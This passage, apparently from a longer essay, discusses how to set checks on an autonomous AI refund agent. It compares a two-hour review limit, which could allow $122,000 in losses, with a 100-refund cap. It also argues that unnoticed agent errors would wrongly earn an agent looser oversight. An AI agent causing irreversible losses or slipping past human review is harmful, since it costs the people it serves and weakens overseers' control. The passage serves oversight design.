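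The same guess can do a lot of harm when mistakes are irreversible. Even a two-hour limit would allow the refund agent to lose up to $122,000 before it stopped. A limit of 100 refunds would be just as simple and would cap the loss at $5,000.

The limit can also change over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching checks to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing them as an agent demonstrates reliability. Relaxing them safely depends on somebody noticing the agent's failures. Yan and colleagues likewise assume, in their model of when a person should take over, that the supervisor sees errors promptly. An agent whose errors went unnoticed would have a clean record and be given longer intervals, leaving more time for the next error to do harm.
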